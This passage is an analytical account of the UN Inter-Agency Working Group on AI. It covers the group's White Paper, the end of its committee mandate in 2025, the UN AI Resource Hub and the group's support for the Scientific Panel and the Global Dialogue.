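At that October session, the working group's leaders, Lamanauskas and (through a UNESCO representative) Ramos, called the group's overall work "crucial in shaping the discussions" of the Advisory Body and a contribution to the Global Digital Compact, according to the Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024). Ramos made a narrower claim about the White Paper, telling the committee that the Advisory Body's final report contained "rich references" to existing UN instruments, based on the paper's analysis.

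Her claim is plausible. The Advisory Body's co-chairs had the preliminary findings about nine months before the final report came out, and its 39 members would have had good reason to take a list of UN instruments from the UN's own staff. But the account of the session does not identify any passage that came from the White Paper.

Similarities between the two texts are weak evidence that the White Paper influenced the Advisory Body, because the White Paper also borrowed from the Advisory Body. The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 listed seven functions for international AI institutions, and the working group considered that list when it chose its own four. In March, HLCP members noticed that the White Paper fitted the interim report well, as one would expect if it had drawn on that report.

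Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body, joined the March session online for a conversation. Committee members suggested that the Body draw on the White Paper. Thigo replied by discussing the cost of AI, the inclusion of more languages and unequal access to technology, and he saw a role for UN agencies in particular sectors. The record includes no commitment to use the paper.

Two civil society organisations, GPD and ECNL (2024), criticised the Advisory Body's interim report for looking at existing institutions, such as those for nuclear weapons and finance, without evaluating how effective they were or how well similar ones for AI would protect human rights. The White Paper partly answers this criticism by explaining why nuclear and aviation safety differ from AI. It does not compare how effective the institutions have been, even though the agency heads had wanted their pros and cons.

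The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, went much further than the White Paper on new institutions. The Advisory Body, whose members served in a personal capacity, proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, among other things. The White Paper recommends none of these. The difference is clearest on science. Both groups thought independent assessments would help governments agree, but the working group wanted to strengthen existing networks, while the Advisory Body wanted a new panel.

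In the Compact, governments chose the second approach and committed to creating the Panel and the Dialogue. They also based AI governance on international law and human rights, as the White Paper recommends, but so did the Advisory Body and many other UN texts of the time. Some governments may have known little about the working group. In 2024 the UN committee in which member states review programmes and coordination recorded a request for more information on the group's timelines, according to a draft report by the United Nations (2024). The White Paper may well have informed the negotiations, but the Compact's main new AI institutions did not come from its recommendations.

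## The end of the committee mandate and the group since 2025

In October 2024 the working group's future depended on the Global Digital Compact, which governments had adopted two weeks earlier. The Compact provided for new UN arrangements on digital matters, and nobody yet knew how much of the group's work they would take over.

### Another twelve months

At HLCP's meeting in Madrid on 7 and 8 October 2024, the co-chairs, Ramos and Lamanauskas, presented the plan for better coordination that the committee had requested in the spring. According to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, the plan covered 12 months. Lamanauskas called it transitional because governments still had to decide how to carry out the Compact. The short extension therefore matched what the group's leaders had proposed.

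Under the half of the plan that dealt with coordination, the group would do more joint work on capacity-building in line with the 2019 road map, build closer ties with other inter-agency bodies, and reach companies and others through UNESCO's forum on AI ethics and the ITU's AI for Good summit. The other half took up White Paper recommendations, including the toolbox and the taxonomy. The ITU and UNESCO promised dedicated resources and invited other agencies to add to them.

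Members wanted the group to continue but thought the plan was too broad for a single year. They thought parts of it were outside HLCP's field, and that operational work and engagement with governments belonged in forums with a mandate for them. They also could not see how the plan fitted with the Compact, particularly with the new coordination office foreseen in its paragraph 72. Most members liked the toolbox, taxonomies and sandboxes but wanted more detail.

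The members then suggested adding a map of skills, a comparison of taxonomies, ethical guidelines for humanitarian work, joint research on AI readiness tools, and a closer look at data.

Ramos replied that the activities would support the discussions on implementing the Compact. Lamanauskas repeated that the group would work with other UN bodies. Neither explained how the group and the new office would divide the work. They probably could not have, because governments had not settled the details of the office and Andersen had told members at the start that implementing the Compact was beyond HLCP's remit.

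HLCP supported the group for another 12 months and sent the plan back for revision. At the same session it closed two other groups, on data governance and on duties to future generations, which had finished their tasks.

### Who else coordinates AI

The High-level Advisory Body proposed an AI office, but in paragraph 72 of the Compact, governments provided for an office with a wider remit, to coordinate the UN system's work on digital technology and cooperate closely with existing mechanisms. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), formerly the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, took on this role. Unlike the ITU and UNESCO, ODET is part of the Secretariat and answers to the Secretary-General.

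He also set up a steering committee in October 2024 to carry out the Pact for the Future, which has the Compact as an annex. The ITU's Secretary-General and ODET co-chair the committee's Working Group on Digital Technologies. The ITU, UNESCO and ODET jointly lead its sub-group on AI, which was set up to follow up the Compact's AI provisions.

The ITU and UNESCO thus led both IAWG-AI and its most obvious replacement. The main difference in leadership was that ODET also helped lead the sub-group. The sub-group had a narrower task, to implement the Compact, while IAWG-AI could take up any AI matter that concerned its members.

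The two groups soon began to meet together. According to an ITU (2025) contribution to a UN commission on science and technology, the joint meetings helped convey the agencies' views to the processes the Compact had started, and included briefings on the negotiations over the Panel and the Dialogue. Joint meetings reduce duplication but also make it harder to explain why the UN needs two groups.

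### From the revised plan to the end of the mandate

HLCP approved the revised plan in March 2025 after two rounds of consultation. The plan's main products were to be an AI toolbox and a common online platform with a standard taxonomy, both due that year.

According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-ninth session* (2025), the Secretary-General, as chair of the CEB, advised during the consultations that it was logical to work through the Working Group on Digital Technologies and ODET now that the Compact had led to new mechanisms. He also noted that IAWG-AI was temporary and had an internal focus.

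Andersen treated this as an instruction. At the HLCP meeting in New York on 1 and 2 April 2025, she told members under "any other business" that the group's mandate would not continue beyond the autumn. The committee had approved the group's new plan weeks before. She expected coordination on AI to continue outside HLCP, notably in the AI sub-group. The record of this item contains no reply from members.

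At that point the group seemed likely to finish its plan and hand over to the sub-group. Governments gave the group a reason to continue on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel's 40 experts are to assess existing research on AI in an annual report, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments and others discuss AI governance.

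CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) quotes a clause that mentions the working group. In it, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange Secretariat support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on capacities across the UN system, "including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI".

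In this clause, governments addressed their request to the Secretary-General. They gave the group no money, did not extend its mandate and did not make it part of the Panel or the Dialogue. But if the group had dissolved in October, the UN would have lost a resource that governments had asked the Secretary-General five weeks earlier to use.

HLCP made its decision in Vienna at its session of 2 and 3 October 2025. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) gives two reasons: HLCP's subsidiary bodies are temporary, and they exist to coordinate within the UN system. The group's temporary status was already in its terms of reference, which had called it "timebound" since 2021. The second reason had become stronger in August, because helping to run a panel and a dialogue for governments goes beyond internal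 coordination.

Neither reason is a criticism of the group's work, and the record contains none. Money may have played a part. HLCP's members discussed severe funding cuts in 2025, and the Secretary-General's reform programme, UN80, includes a review of coordination bodies, but nothing in the record connects the cuts or the reforms with the decision on the group.

Lamanauskas presented the group's final report with Max Kendrick, who coordinated AI work in the office of UNESCO's Director-General. They proposed to turn the group into a stand-alone mechanism outside HLCP, and promised to consult its members on new terms of reference and working methods. The proposal "found strong support" in the committee, whose members showed considerable interest in helping to set up the mechanism. They also wanted its work to complement that of the UN's computing centre, the Internet Governance Forum and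 ODET.

In its formal conclusion, HLCP thanked the group, took note of the final report and ended the mandate. It did not create the new mechanism or approve any terms for it, which would have been odd because the mechanism was outside HLCP's remit.

Leaving the committee was not unusual. At the same session, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime presented plans for a similar mechanism on organised crime, also outside HLCP, with rotating co-chairs and six joint actions. The AI group's arrangements were less settled when it left, though it had a nearly finished product to maintain.

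### The UN AI Resource Hub

The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) built the UN AI Resource Hub, the common online platform from the revised plan, for the working group. It opened on 15 December 2025, listing over 750 AI initiatives from more than 50 UN entities, according to ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*.

Anyone can search the Hub by sector, region or theme. The search uses a fixed set of categories for all agencies, so a training course should have the same label whichever agency runs it. An entry typically shows the organisation, the places covered, a description and the type of activity. The Hub also links to more specialised sites, such as the International Labour Organization's observatory on AI and work. The ITU announced a generative AI interface as the next step.

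The entries under *Browse Activities* in the UN AI Resource Hub vary widely. The World Food Programme uses AI to estimate where people lack vitamins and minerals. The secretariat of the UN's desertification convention has tested satellite images and deep learning for monitoring mines in South Africa and Lesotho. UNICEF has a tool that turns text into speech for people with speech impairments. An "activity" can also be a document, such as a report to the General Assembly on the right to privacy.

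The practical use for a government is to find out who has already tried something. An official in a neighbouring country who wants to monitor mines could find the pilot and ask its staff what went wrong, and an agency could do the same before paying for a similar tool.

How well this works depends on the entries. UN staff submit and update their own, and each organisation has a focal point for this, according to the UN AI Resource Hub (2025). The results can be confusing. One entry on the hub's home page appears under the Food and Agriculture Organization but describes a training project run by the ITU. On the browse page, the same entry lists its regions as Africa and "Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States", alongside Sri Lanka and Peru, which are in neither. There may be a good explanation, such as a joint project in many countries, but a user would have to ask for it.

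The co-chairs told HLCP in October 2025, before the launch, that the Hub had over 700 initiatives. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), an account of the agency's AI work for its governing council, says the total had passed 800 by 30 March 2026. Better records may again explain some of the growth, since ITU inventoried more than 100 of its own AI activities in 2025, which also helped to improve the Hub.

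The Hub is separate from the annual report on UN activities on AI, which the ITU prepares from other agencies' contributions. Agencies can update the Hub at any time. The figure of 729 projects for 2024 comes from the ITU's *UN Activities on AI Report 2024* (2024), to which 53 entities contributed. The ITU's summary of the previous edition gives 408 projects from 47 entities, but the ITU has since used 406.

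The Hub drew on the annual report, so the two totals overlap, and adding them would count some projects twice. The totals are also not evidence that UN projects rose from 406 to 800, because they come from different collections.

Neither collection's total measures results. A two-day workshop and a national warning system each count as one project, and an agency can look busier by splitting one programme into five entries. For the ITU's internal inventory, staff also assessed each activity's priority, risk, funding and potential for growth, and considered whether to expand, keep or close it. A government would learn far more from similar assessments of all 800 projects than from the total.

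### The group's status in late 2026

The UN Chief Executives Board lists the working group with the dates "2020-2025". The ITU says on its website that the group has become a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat.

Both descriptions can be correct. The CEB gives the dates of the mandate under HLCP, which ended, while the ITU describes the agencies' cooperation, which continued under the same name and leaders. ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026), another report for its council, includes both facts in the same paragraph.

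The ITU's description "stable" is harder to confirm. *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) already used the word on 10 December 2025, about ten weeks after the co-chairs had promised to consult members on new terms of reference. The ITU's page and its 2026 reports on the group do not mention new terms, so it is unclear whether members have agreed on any. The page still lists the four tasks from 2021, which suggests that the group is carrying on much as before.

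The ITU and UNESCO still co-chair the group and serve as its secretariat. The ITU does its part of the work at the level of the Deputy Secretary-General, and its focal point is Preetam Maloor, who was already a co-lead in 2022. The ITU's documents do not name a current co-chair from UNESCO.

They do not name a body to which the group reports, either. The ITU tells its council about the group, which makes the ITU answerable to its own member states but does not make the group answerable to the UN system. The group also no longer has a regular place on HLCP's agenda, and so has lost its regular route to the HLCP approval and CEB endorsement that gave the Principles and the White Paper their standing. It could presumably still ask HLCP to consider a text.

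These documents include no budget for the group. The ITU and UNESCO promised resources in 2024, so they most likely pay for the secretariat from their own funds, while other agencies contribute staff time. In 2026 the ITU asked its council for additional money for its AI-related activities in general, not specifically for the group.

The size of the group is uncertain. The ITU reported over 60 member entities on 30 March 2026 and over 40 on 10 April, though the lower figure may refer to the group's time under HLCP.

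The overlap with other bodies also continues. In April 2026 the ITU still listed the AI sub-group of the Working Group on Digital Technologies separately from IAWG-AI, with different focal points. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) has its own programme. In September, the "AI Governance" menu on its website for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026) included the Panel, the Dialogue and an "AI Governance for Humanity Lab", but not the working group. A website menu is thin evidence, but it suggests that someone looking for the UN's work on AI could easily miss the group.

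### Work for the Panel and the Dialogue

The ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office support both the Panel and the Dialogue. ODET coordinates the support for the Panel, and the ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the first Dialogue. The ITU and UNESCO also lead the working group, so their work as members of the joint secretariats can be mistaken for the group's, but the group is not the secretariat of either body.

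The UN announced the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. The ITU reported that it had played an active part in the selection and had used the working group to coordinate across the UN system, but it did not explain what the coordination involved. Agencies may have suggested or commented on candidates, or only received updates.

The organisers of the Dialogue used the working group to consult UN agencies on the topics, structure and programme, and they also consulted governments, companies, civil society and others. The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The Panel's preliminary report was the basis for discussions on opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights.

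Afterwards, the ITU wrote in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that it had coordinated the preparations and was still mobilising expertise through the working group. The text does not identify any topic, speaker or proposal that came from the group's consultation, so the group's influence on the programme is unknown.

In December 2025, two months after HLCP ended the mandate, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 on the UN's long-running work on the information society. According to the ITU, the resolution requires the group to map the UN's capacity-building initiatives on AI. The ITU also mentions new AI fellowships and research programmes, but does not make clear whether the group is responsible for them. The Hub should make the mapping easier, since it already labels training courses and fellowships. The ITU's March 2026 report included no results from the mapping.

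The ITU reports the group's work alongside much of its own, including AI training courses, work on technical standards, and AI for Good, a summit and year-round programme. The ITU runs AI for Good, though the programme has over 50 UN partners, very close to the number of members in the working group, and its website hosts the Hub. The Hub is the group's product, even though only three agencies built it.

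The group's work for the Panel and the Dialogue may be temporary too. Governments plan to review the Compact in 2027 and can then decide whether the two should continue. The group's support role depends on that decision, but the Hub and the exchange of information between agencies do not.
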